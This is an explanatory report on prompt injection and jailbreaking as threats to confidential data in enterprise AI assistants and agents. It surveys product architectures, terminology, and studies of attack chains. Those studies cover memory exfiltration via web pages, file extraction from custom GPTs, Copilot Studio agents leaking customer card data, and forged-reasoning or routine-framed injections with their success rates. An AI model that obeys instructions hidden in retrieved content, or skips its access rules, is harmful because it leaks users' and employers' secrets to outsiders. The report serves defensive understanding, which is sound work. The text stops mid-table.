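# Prompt injection and jailbreaking as threats to confidential data in enterprise AI tools

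## Enterprise AI tools and the confidential data they reach

An enterprise AI tool is a language-model product that an organisation uses with its own data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and draws on the mail, chats and documents that a company keeps there. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise can connect to Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack and a company's own software. Such a product is an assistant when it answers questions and an agent when it also takes actions, such as sending a message or changing a customer record. One product can be both, depending on which features an administrator has turned on.

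Companies buy enterprise AI tools because the tools can read confidential material, and that access also makes them targets. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts text where the tool will read it, and the model may follow that text as an instruction. The person using the tool can also jailbreak the model, which means getting it to break rules that its developer or operator set. Either attack can cause the tool to disclose what it has read.

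A finance analyst might ask an AI assistant to summarise the week's email. The analyst's account also holds a draft contract for an unannounced acquisition, and one of the emails comes from a hostile outsider.

### From request to answer

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. Its developer trains it first to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions. The model cannot access anyone's mailbox on its own. When it produces an answer, it can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is all the text it is processing at that point. Most of the rest of an enterprise AI tool supplies that context or acts on what the model writes.

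In the analyst's case, the context starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the vendor or the employer about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. Users normally don't see it. The analyst's request comes next, followed by the results of retrieval, the step that searches mail, files or databases and adds what it finds to the context. Microsoft calls this "grounding". According to Microsoft, Copilot takes the user's prompt, searches the organisation's Microsoft 365 data through an interface called Microsoft Graph, and adds what it finds to the prompt. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the app. The model therefore receives the analyst's request and a week of emails, including the outsider's.

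According to Microsoft, Copilot can draw on work data (such as emails, files, chats and meetings), the web, and anything the user attaches. For people with a Copilot add-on licence, the setting that lets Copilot use work data is on by default.

A connector is a link that lets the tool read from or write to another system, such as a mailbox. OpenAI calls its connectors "apps". According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), an app first runs a small search that returns only metadata, then fetches content for the few items that the request needs, and the model receives the relevant snippets as context. To set up an app, the analyst signs in to the outside service and approves the connection, and OpenAI stores a token, a kind of revocable key. Software outside the model uses the token, which never enters the model's context, so an attacker has little chance of getting the model to reveal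 it. This does not protect the documents that the token gives access to.

The model can also have tools, which are operations such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. The model requests an operation by writing out a call in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out. Administrators can allow "read" actions, which fetch data, separately from "write" actions, which change something in the other system. Whether a person must approve an action varies between deployments. The June 2026 whitepaper states that ChatGPT asks the user before any external write action, but it also describes settings that relax this. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, a help page from November 2026, lists the options. Under the strictest setting, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. Under looser settings, it can read without asking, or low-risk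 actions are approved automatically. For some apps, an administrator can let it do everything without asking. For the agents that employees build inside a ChatGPT workspace, the builder decides when the tool asks.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to a model through this protocol. The customer or a third party may run the server outside the vendor's environment. OpenAI does not vet custom MCP servers and advises organisations to treat anything they send to one as shared externally, because the server could be malicious.

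Finally, many tools have a memory, which carries details from earlier sessions into the context of later ones. Microsoft says that when saved memories are turned on, Copilot automatically saves key information from chats.

### Who takes part, and what they can see

An AI assistant can normally reach whatever the employee using it has permission to see. Microsoft says Copilot can access only the organisational data that the signed-in user may open.

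An employer's administrators can see more than some employees might expect. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users that an administrator may be able to access, export and audit their prompts, uploaded files, outputs and conversation history. In a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, only a workspace owner can create credentials with the most sensitive compliance permissions. Administrators can also search Microsoft Copilot conversations, which Microsoft says include "temporary" chats.

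The tool vendor runs the product and processes customer data on its servers under contract, but a different company may provide the model. Microsoft, for example, offers Anthropic's models in Copilot. Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, which means it handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft's rollout plan for early 2026 had these models on by default for most commercial customers, off by default in the EU, EFTA countries and the UK, and unavailable in government clouds. So an analyst in Chicago and a colleague in Frankfurt could use the same product while different companies process their text.

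Services that the tool consults also receive some information. Microsoft gave an example in documentation from 2024. A user writes that the company is considering buying a firm named Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its public finances. Copilot sends the Bing search engine two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without the user's or the organisation's identifier. Bing does not receive the sentence about the acquisition. OpenAI makes a similar commitment that its apps receive only the information in the specific request and get no general access to the user's memories. These measures limit how much data leaves by default, but they protect less if an attacker can influence what the model puts into the request.

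The outsider has no account or permissions and sees none of this, but can still add text to the context. They can email the analyst, publish a web page that retrieval later picks up, or share a document that it picks up in the same way.

### The data at stake

Employees type or upload some of the data in a session, such as the analyst's question or a spreadsheet of forecasts. They at least have a chance to consider whether to share it.

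The tool retrieves other data itself, using the employee's permissions. A search can bring up the acquisition contract even if the analyst has forgotten that it is in the account. How much the tool can reach depends on the mail and shared files that have accumulated over years, and hardly at all on the analyst's current request.

Copilot can also draw on memories saved from earlier sessions. If the analyst discussed the acquisition with it in March, a saved memory might record that they are working on it. Microsoft described how these memories work in documentation from May 2026, when the feature was still in preview. Copilot keeps them in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, and a company's retention rules for chats don't apply to them. Administrators can search for memories and delete them, or turn the feature off, but they cannot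 restrict what kinds of information Copilot saves, and the audit log does not record memory actions.

### How much sensitive data goes in

The best available numbers call for some caution because they come from companies that sell protection against the problem. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) draws on billions of data movements at 222 companies and finds that nearly 40% of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive corporate data. TechIntelPro's *Cyberhaven 2026* (2026) puts the share at 39.7% of data movements into AI tools and adds that employees enter sensitive data about once every three days on average. The share has risen steeply from Cyberhaven's earlier figures, which HRD's *Sensitive corporate data increasingly flowing into AI tools* reports as 10.7% in 2023, 27.4% a year later and 34.8% in the 2025 report, with source code the most common type of sensitive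 data.

The 39.7% figure is a share of what goes into AI tools, not a share of a company's secrets. Cyberhaven (2026) describes its method as counting real data movements across its own customer base, so the sample consists of firms that already pay for this kind of monitoring. The figure also seems to cover mainly what people paste and upload. It probably wouldn't include a contract that Copilot retrieves from a mailbox within Microsoft's cloud, which is the kind of data most at risk in the analyst's case.

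Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports an analysis of 989.3 billion AI transactions during 2025 by Zscaler, a cloud security company. Zscaler's customers transferred 18,033 terabytes to AI applications, 93% more than the year before. That figure covers enterprise data in general, not just the sensitive data mentioned in the headline. Traffic to ChatGPT broke companies' data-loss rules over 410 million times, up 99%. This count is a closer measure of sensitive data, but a violation only means that a filter found a match, and some of those transfers may never have gone through.

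None of these figures measures harm, but a survey reported in Mitchell (2026), *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, comes a little closer. BlackFog, another security vendor, commissioned a poll of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Some 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools, and a company-approved tool was involved in 77% of the affected organisations. The second figure suggests that banning unapproved tools would not be enough. However, "exposure" is a broad term, and the percentages don't separate attacks from careless uploads.

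### Leaks that need no attack on the model

Much of the worry about AI and company secrets concerns risks other than prompt injection and jailbreaking, such as the provider's retention of chats. Stored chats can leak through an ordinary breach or come out in a lawsuit. In ChatGPT's business plans, OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, unless the owner of an Enterprise workspace sets a limit of at least 90 days. Deleted conversations leave OpenAI's systems within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise, according to its entry in Slack's app directory. Qualifying customers who build directly on OpenAI's models can opt for no retention, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

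People also fear that a provider will train its next model on their data. The big vendors' contracts mostly rule this out for business accounts. OpenAI does not train on business data by default, and Microsoft does not use prompts, responses or work data to train foundation models. The exposure is greater when employees use personal accounts. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through non-corporate accounts. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), which measures the share of conversations rather than users, finds that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place on personal accounts, and warns that the data in them could be used to train public models.

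The third concern is files that colleagues have shared too widely inside the company. Microsoft tells customers that Copilot surfaces anything the user has permission to view, and urges them to set permissions correctly. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that this guidance still held after an update in August 2026. If someone in human resources once shared a salary file with the whole company, it may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches everything can turn it up in response to an innocent question, without an attacker or a software fault. Oversharing also gives the analyst access to unneeded files, which a successful attack could then disclose.

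### Acting with someone else's access

Least privilege is an old rule in security engineering that a program should get only the access its task needs. Copilot's permission check falls short of this rule because it limits access by person rather than by task. The analyst's task on Friday needs one week of mail, but the assistant can reach everything the analyst can, including the contract.

That gap can make the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none. Suppose the outsider's email gets the assistant to look up the contract. The permission check verifies only that the analyst may read the document, not who initiated the search, so it passes just as it would if the analyst had asked for the contract.

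The outsider would still need a way to get the text out of the company, and the attack might fail there. But it may not require the analyst to make a mistake, whereas older email attacks generally depended on someone opening an attachment or following a link. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the tool, such as asking for a summary of the week's mail.

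## Prompt injection and jailbreaking told apart

An outsider can use an email to make the analyst's assistant act against the company. The analyst can also do this alone, by persuading the model to ignore a rule that the employer wrote. Both attacks use ordinary language to get a model to do what it should not, and people in the industry often call both prompt injection. The difference matters for confidential data because the outsider has no access and relies on the analyst's, while the analyst already has some access and wants more.

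Three questions tell the attacks apart: who writes the hostile text, whose rules the model breaks, and who bears the harm.

In prompt injection, the model's context contains untrusted text alongside trusted instructions, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction too. If the text arrives in an email, a web page or other content that the tool reads, the attack is *indirect* prompt injection. An outsider writes the text, and the model goes against the instructions of the user, who asked only for a summary, for example, and usually against the employer's rules as well. The attack harms both the user and the employer, and the user may never see the text that caused it.

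In a jailbreak, the user writes text that gets the model to break rules set by the developer that trained it or by the operator, the organisation that deployed it. The user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on the operator, on people whose records the operator holds, or on the public.

The definitions overlap at one point. Suppose a customer types something into a shop's support bot that makes the model ignore the shop's system prompt. This is prompt injection, because untrusted text has overridden trusted instructions, and security writers often call it *direct* prompt injection. It is also a jailbreak, because the customer has got the model to break the operator's rules. But the answers to the three questions are those of a jailbreak, and "jailbreak" is the more useful name when the concern is who can see which information.

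### Where the terms came from

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The name "prompt injection" spread in September, when the independent developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, applied it to examples that Riley Goodside had posted on Twitter the day before. Goodside's examples used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for translation. In this kind of application, the developer writes an instruction to translate, and the software adds whatever the user types. Goodside's input told GPT-3 to ignore the instruction, and it printed a phrase he had chosen instead of a translation, even when the instruction warned about such tricks.

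Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can make the database run that text as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the text separately so that the database never runs the text. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

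In these first examples the attacker was the user, and the only secret at risk was the prompt itself. Willison got GPT-3 to print the developer's instructions and pointed out that a startup's whole product might one day depend on a carefully written prompt. Days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, called the two outcomes "goal hijacking", where the model does a different task, and "prompt leaking", where it reveals its instructions.

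In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could leave text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and that the model might then follow instructions in it during somebody else's session. They called this indirect prompt injection. The victim was now the user, who had been the attacker in the 2022 examples. Most of the concern about enterprise AI tools starts from indirect injection.

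Phone owners used "jailbreaking" to mean removing a manufacturer's restrictions, and chatbot users borrowed the word for getting around a model's refusals. By 2024 people were confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection so much that Willison tried to distinguish them in a post that is now part of the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on language models that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the models themselves. Willison argues that an attack is not prompt injection unless it involves joining trusted and untrusted text.

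Even specialists have confused the two. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admits having long considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, before a conversation on X corrected this. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison explained the distinction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complains that many people still think prompt injection means typing tricky prompts into a chatbot.

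Willison draws the line between the terms slightly differently from the one above. He limits jailbreaking to defeating safeguards trained into the model, so getting around an operator's system prompt is prompt injection, whoever does it. He concedes that there is a lot of overlap, since many chat products put their restrictions in a system prompt. His narrower definition works well for consumer chatbots, where the worry is mostly that a model will help with something dangerous. But no model developer could train in a company's rules about its own data, such as a rule that warehouse staff may not see the sales forecast, so the operator has to supply them. It therefore helps to count breaking an operator's rules as jailbreaking too.

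### One category or two

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks prompt injection first on its list of security risks for language-model applications. In the 2025 entry, which circulates in Japanese as *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, OWASP notes that people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. It classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety rules entirely. Jailbreaking falls under prompt injection because OWASP defines the latter broadly, as any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The definition in the 2026 edition is just as broad. It covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious actors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited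 Incidents* (2026).

The single category is defensible because both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. Pillar Security, a vendor that wants the terms kept separate, concedes that the grouping has an internal logic and simplifies the taxonomy. A broad category also helps people who sort bug reports, because a report shows the input and what the model did with it, but not always who would supply that input in a real attack. The two attacks also share methods. In *What is a prompt injection attack?*, IBM treats them as distinct techniques but notes that prompt injection can jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed.

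The main reason to treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate categories is that their remedies differ, as OWASP's 2025 entry says. Application developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how the application handles input. Preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms, which is largely the job of the company that trains the model.

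Confusing the two can also lead a company to buy the wrong product. Willison gives the example of a detector sold as protection against prompt injection but trained on known jailbreaks. It might well catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe, but it could miss a line in an email asking the assistant to find the latest sales figures and send them to an outside address. That request is harmless in itself, and plenty of employees make it every day. It becomes an attack only because of who wrote it, which a detector can't determine from the wording alone.

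Another argument concerns where the fault lies. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, defines prompt injection as a mistake by developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, goes further, arguing that the injection itself may be unavoidable and that in around 95% of cases the actual flaw is what the application lets the model do afterwards. The 95% is one bug hunter's estimate, and Thacker has a stake in the matter because people who report such flaws lose money when the terms are confused. Still, the point also applies to jailbreaks of business tools, since a bot can disclose a salary only if somebody has given it access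 to that information.

OWASP's grouping of prompt injection and jailbreaking causes few problems in a general checklist, but separating them is more useful for protecting confidential data. A company has to decide whose access should apply to each piece of text the model reads, and that requires asking who wrote the text.

The choice of categories may also affect the statistics. OWASP (2026) presents its latest edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the project collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. These incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest, Respan reports. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, which may be right, is that teams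 fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. Another possible explanation is that some cases were counted under "Sensitive information disclosure", a separate entry at number two on the same list. Prompt injection is a cause and disclosure is a result, so a leak whose cause nobody established would most naturally be counted as disclosure.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Four situations show where the three questions give a clear answer and where they don't.

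| Case | Who writes the text | Whose rules the model breaks | Who bears the harm | Most useful name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee talks an HR bot into showing colleagues' pay | The user | The employer's | The colleagues and the employer | Jailbreak |
| A customer draws internal documents out of a public support bot | The user | The company's, if it set any | The company | Jailbreak, or no attack on the model |
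| A link opens an assistant with a question already filled in | An outsider | The user's and the employer's | The user and the employer | Prompt injection, but not indirect |
| An honest email says "forward this to accounts" | A correspondent with no bad intent | Possibly the user's | Often nobody | An error, or correct behaviour |

The definitions differ on how to classify the HR bot case. By Willison's definitions, the employee has carried out a prompt injection if the rule about pay is in a system prompt. OWASP's 2025 entry would cover it under either name. Arguing over terms can hide the worse problem that the bot could read everyone's pay. If it logs in to the payroll system with an account that can view every salary, only a sentence in the system prompt protects the colleagues' records.

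Whether a leak from the public support bot counts as a jailbreak depends largely on whether the company set a rule against it. Suppose the company loaded a folder of manuals into the bot and overlooked an internal price list among them. A customer asks an ordinary question about discounts, retrieval finds the list, and the model quotes from it without the customer having tricked anyone. If the system prompt said to keep the list private and the customer argued the model out of it, that would be a jailbreak. The company loses the same information in both cases, and the fix for both is to take the price list out of the folder.

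A link that contains a prompt is harder to classify. Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so an outsider can write the question, put it in a link and send the link to an employee. When the employee opens it, the outsider's words appear in the box where the employee would normally type. If the product submits them automatically, the model receives them as the employee's own request. This can't be a jailbreak, since the employee is the victim, and it isn't indirect prompt injection, since the tool did not find the text in a document or an email. A defence that treats retrieved content as untrusted would let the text through, because it arrives as trusted user input.

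The attack closely resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request with the visitor's logged-in authority. It exploits the assumption that whatever is in the input box came from the user. Somebody must open the link, so the attack is not zero-click.

The honest email contains no attack. A supplier sends an invoice and asks the reader to forward it to accounts. If the analyst asked only for a summary and the assistant forwards the message anyway, the model has followed an instruction in its data, as it does in a prompt injection, though the result may be harmless. If the analyst had asked the assistant to deal with routine mail, forwarding the invoice would have been right. A fraudster could send a fake invoice with the same wording. Whether the assistant should comply therefore depends on what the user authorised and who made the request,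 not on the wording alone.

In a case David C describes, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Like the supplier, the candidate wrote instructions into a document that somebody else's model would read. The supplier was addressing a person, not the model, but the model receives both sets of instructions as text in a document.

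### When an outsider uses jailbreaking methods

Some attacks need both prompt injection and jailbreaking. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, built one against ChatGPT, using invented personal data. The victim asks the chatbot to summarise a web page that looks harmless. Instructions hidden in the page redirect the model to the attacker's task, which is to send a detail from the chatbot's memory to the attacker's server. Models often refuse such requests, so the hidden instructions first lead the model to another page with jailbreak-style text intended to overcome the refusal.

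The researchers tested the redirection step separately, on a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3 and with prompts in Korean. Their new technique worked in 121 of 168 single attempts (about 72%), compared with 4 of 136 (about 3%) for an older technique. They successfully ran the complete chain on ChatGPT 5.2 as a proof of concept. Their server logged the chatbot's request for the first page, then its request for the page with the jailbreak text, and, five seconds after the first request, the fictitious victim's date of birth.

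The 72% therefore covers only the redirection, not the theft of data. The researchers assess the complete chain qualitatively and give no success rate for it. The attacker also has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, which is easy enough for "summarise this page" but harder for a specific question. Both models are now a generation old, and the product was a general chatbot that wasn't connected to any company's files.

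The chain shows that an attack can use a jailbreaking method without being a jailbreak. The text that overcame the refusal was in the style of a jailbreak, and the paper calls it jailbreak text. But an outsider wrote it and the user was the victim, so by the three questions the whole chain is indirect prompt injection. An employer who trusts all staff not to jailbreak the assistant still needs a model that resists jailbreaking, because outsiders can use the same methods through a web page.

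### What a jailbreak can expose

A person who jailbreaks a business tool can reach any data that the tool can read but they cannot. A personal assistant such as Copilot exposes little this way because it is limited to files that the signed-in user may open, but a bot that many people share can expose a great deal.

The system prompt is the easiest target because it is in the context from the start. Early leaks were mostly embarrassing. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. A business bot's prompt may hold more useful information, such as the refund amount below which no human checks the claim. In its 2026 list, OWASP widened its entry on leaked system prompts and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Respan's summary, the entry now also covers policy text that the bot retrieves, descriptions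 of its tools and the criteria in its workflows. A leak becomes a security matter when it gives away secrets or helps an attacker do substantially more. OWASP advises never treating the system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control, which rules out putting passwords in it.

Users can also extract documents uploaded to a shared bot. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested 25 customised versions of ChatGPT to which their builders had uploaded files. They extracted text from the files of all 25, using at most two questions each. With 100 questions, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word. These results come from the models of that time and are weak evidence of how often a current model would comply. But the arrangement they exploited is still common. A builder uploads files once, everyone who can use the bot queries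 the same files, and the bot doesn't check which of those people may read which page.

The most serious exposure comes from records that a bot reads with its own access rights. A company that builds a bot for customers or staff often gives it its own account in the customer database or payroll system, since this is simpler than having each person sign in. Every request then comes from the same authorised account, so the database cannot distinguish one user from another. The builder writes in the system prompt that the bot should show people only their own records. A user who gets the model to ignore that instruction can reach everything the account can read. The bot is then a confused deputy, in this case with its access misused by its own user.

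A company can also train a model further on its own documents. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and researchers have got models to repeat them. If a model memorises passages from company documents, no permission check can protect them, because the model can repeat them without fetching the documents.

### Where software checks access outside the model

An employee gains very little from a jailbreak under the opposite arrangement, in which the HR bot has no account of its own and uses the access of whoever is talking to it. If the employee persuades the model to ignore all its instructions and asks for a colleague's salary, the model writes a call for the colleague's record. The software around the model sends the call to the payroll system with a token that identifies the employee. The payroll system checks what that employee may see and refuses, so only an error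 message enters the model's context. The model might invent a salary if pressed, but it cannot disclose the real one because it never received it.

This works only if the employee's identity comes from the login. In some designs, the model supplies an employee number when it makes the call, and the payroll system returns the matching records. The model then controls access, even though the lookup resembles an access check, and a user who can jailbreak the model can change the number. The check must also happen before the data enter the context. Filtering salaries out of finished answers is much harder, because the model already has the figures and can express them in many forms.

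Checking the user's access does not stop indirect prompt injection, because the analyst is allowed to read the acquisition contract that the outsider wants. David C relays a principle, from an exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This principle covers both attacks. In a jailbreak the text comes from the user, so a bot limited to the user's own access already complies. To comply when reading the outsider's email, the assistant would have to give up its access to the contract as soon as it read the message, and few buyers would expect that of a product meant to work across a whole mailbox.

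### Agents built in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build agents with little or no programming, so those who set up an agent's access may have no background in security. Two security companies have shown what can happen as a result.

In a demonstration Tenable described in December 2025, its researchers built a travel-booking agent, connected it to invented customer records that included payment card details, and told it to verify a customer's identity before sharing or changing anything. They then typed to it as a customer would and got it to reveal other customers' records, including card details, and to change the price of a trip to zero. This is a jailbreak by the three questions, although Tenable also called it prompt injection. The identity rule was an instruction to the model, but the agent's connection to the records let it read and edit all of them. If the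 software had limited each session to one verified customer's booking, the same conversation would not have exposed other customers' records.

Zenity presented its work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Its researchers built a customer-service agent modelled on one that Microsoft had promoted as a success story. The agent monitored a mailbox, looked up the sender in company records and passed the enquiry to the right member of staff. When the researchers emailed it, it sent back customer data from its files and from a connected Salesforce database, without any employee having to open or approve anything.

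The attack on Zenity's agent is hard to classify. Anyone who emails a customer-service mailbox is in a sense the agent's user, which would make this a jailbreak. But the text also reached the model as content the tool had read, without anyone at the company asking for it, so it looks like indirect prompt injection. The label matters less here than usual because either way a stranger wrote the text, and the agent responded using access that no stranger should have had.

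Both companies sell protection for AI agents, and both attacked agents they had built themselves. Neither demonstration gives a success rate or shows how many real companies set up their agents this way. They do show that a builder could follow the product's normal steps, write a sensible rule in plain English, and end up with an agent that gave strangers its records. Tenable's agent had a clear instruction to check who was asking, but the customer could still get it to skip the check.

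## Why models obey instructions hidden in data

Tenable's travel agent had its identity rule and the customer's message in the same context, and it followed the message. An assistant that obeys an outsider's email fails in much the same way. Both failures result from how a language model receives text and what its developers train it to do with that text.

### One sequence of tokens

Software joins everything in the context, including the employer's rules, the analyst's request and the outsider's email, into a single text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "send" starts with the same embedding whoever wrote it. The model then computes what comes next from all the embeddings together.

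In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset, using the token vocabularies of three models. Between 62% and 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages. This overlap shows that vocabulary alone can't separate instructions from data, though any two large collections of ordinary writing would probably overlap a good deal.

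The software also adds labels that identify each part of the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes their origin. An early model given a question might continue with another question, so people began writing prompts as transcripts, with one line for the user and one for the assistant. Developers later replaced these lines with formal role markers, which show where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning and the output of a tool begin and end. An email the assistant retrieves would normally carry the tool marker.

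But role markers are tokens too, and Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker can forge them by writing them into a document. Ye and colleagues treat the markers as under the provider's control, which is fair for a product that strips reserved markers out of incoming text. Even a genuine marker only changes the numbers that the model computes for the text around it. That text can still influence the answer, and nothing could prevent this completely, because the assistant has to use the email to summarise it.

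Models so often obey text hidden in data because of how they are trained. Developers train a model on requests paired with good responses, and reward it for doing what the request asks. They also train it to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. The model therefore has to learn from examples to carry out a sentence in one part of the sequence but treat it only as material to work on in another. An instruction in an email looks a lot like the ones it learned to carry out. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan add in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, that training aims at the average case, whereas security depends on rare ones.

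### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

David C thinks comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix like parameterised queries. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries rely on this distinction, which a language model lacks because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

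Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, or mark for it which parts are data. David C sees these measures as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, its task may not be suitable for a language model.

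Another difference is that a database can store an email without interpreting it, while the analyst's assistant must interpret it because a good summary of a supplier's message includes what the supplier wants done.

SQL injection became known in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of leaks. David C fears a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which data written into a computer's memory runs as program code. Containing buffer overflows took about three decades and several layers of protection. But in both cases engineers could eventually make the machine enforce a boundary between code and data, and it is not clear that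 anyone can do this for a language model.

### How a model represents who is speaking

A model that obeys instructions in an email might represent the text correctly as tool output and follow it anyway, or it might represent the text as the user's own words. The model's answers look the same either way, so Ye and colleagues examined its internal states.

The researchers took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placed each passage separately inside the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify which marker surrounded each token from the model's internal state at that token. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only from the markers' effect on that state. The probe gives a probability for each role, and the researchers call the user role's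 probability "Userness".

They first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role, while the other text scored 5% or less. When the researchers removed every marker, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. The writing style produced the same internal trace as a marker and outweighed a real marker that contradicted it.

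The test closest to an enterprise tool used 200 real conversations and four models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers put user-written text inside tool markers, much as retrieval might deliver a hostile email. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have fallen to nearly zero if the markers determined which role the models assigned to the text. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

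The same probes help explain why models give less weight to rules deep in a long system prompt. Tokens scored steadily lower for the system role the later they appeared, and inserting more system markers did not restore the score.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the internal label affects behaviour by giving an agent access to a file of secrets and asking it to summarise a web page that told it to upload the file. Across 100 attacks with one attempt each, ordinary injections worked 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, style evidently mattered far more than the quality of the argument. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but removing the model's style from the forged reasoning while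 keeping the argument cut success from 61% to 10%.

The researchers also wrapped one fixed instruction to steal data in 212 different framings and made 1,000 single attempts. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the instruction's Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. This is a correlation, so a framing that raises Userness might also make the instruction more effective in some other way. That is less likely because Userness still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role each framing claimed. The probes covered only four models, none of them a leading commercial one.

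Many injections still fail. Ye and colleagues think this is mostly because training has covered familiar attacks, and that models don't reliably track where text came from. If they are right, a well-trained model should resist wordings covered in training but do much worse when the same request takes an unfamiliar form.

### Hostile requests that look like ordinary work

Rahman and Kim (2026) found roughly that pattern in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent an invented secret, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address, and a request to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret elsewhere. The tools recorded what the agent tried to do without carrying it out, and each attempt was a single decision. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret when given the hostile page but not when given a clean one.

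Ten kinds of crude injection, tried 20 times each, succeeded in 19.5% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, 10% on GPT-4o mini and none on GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the page so that sending the secret looked like a routine step in handling it. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of these attempts overall, and in every attempt with the two most effective versions.

| Model | Success of crude injections | Success when reframed as routine work |
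|---|---|---|
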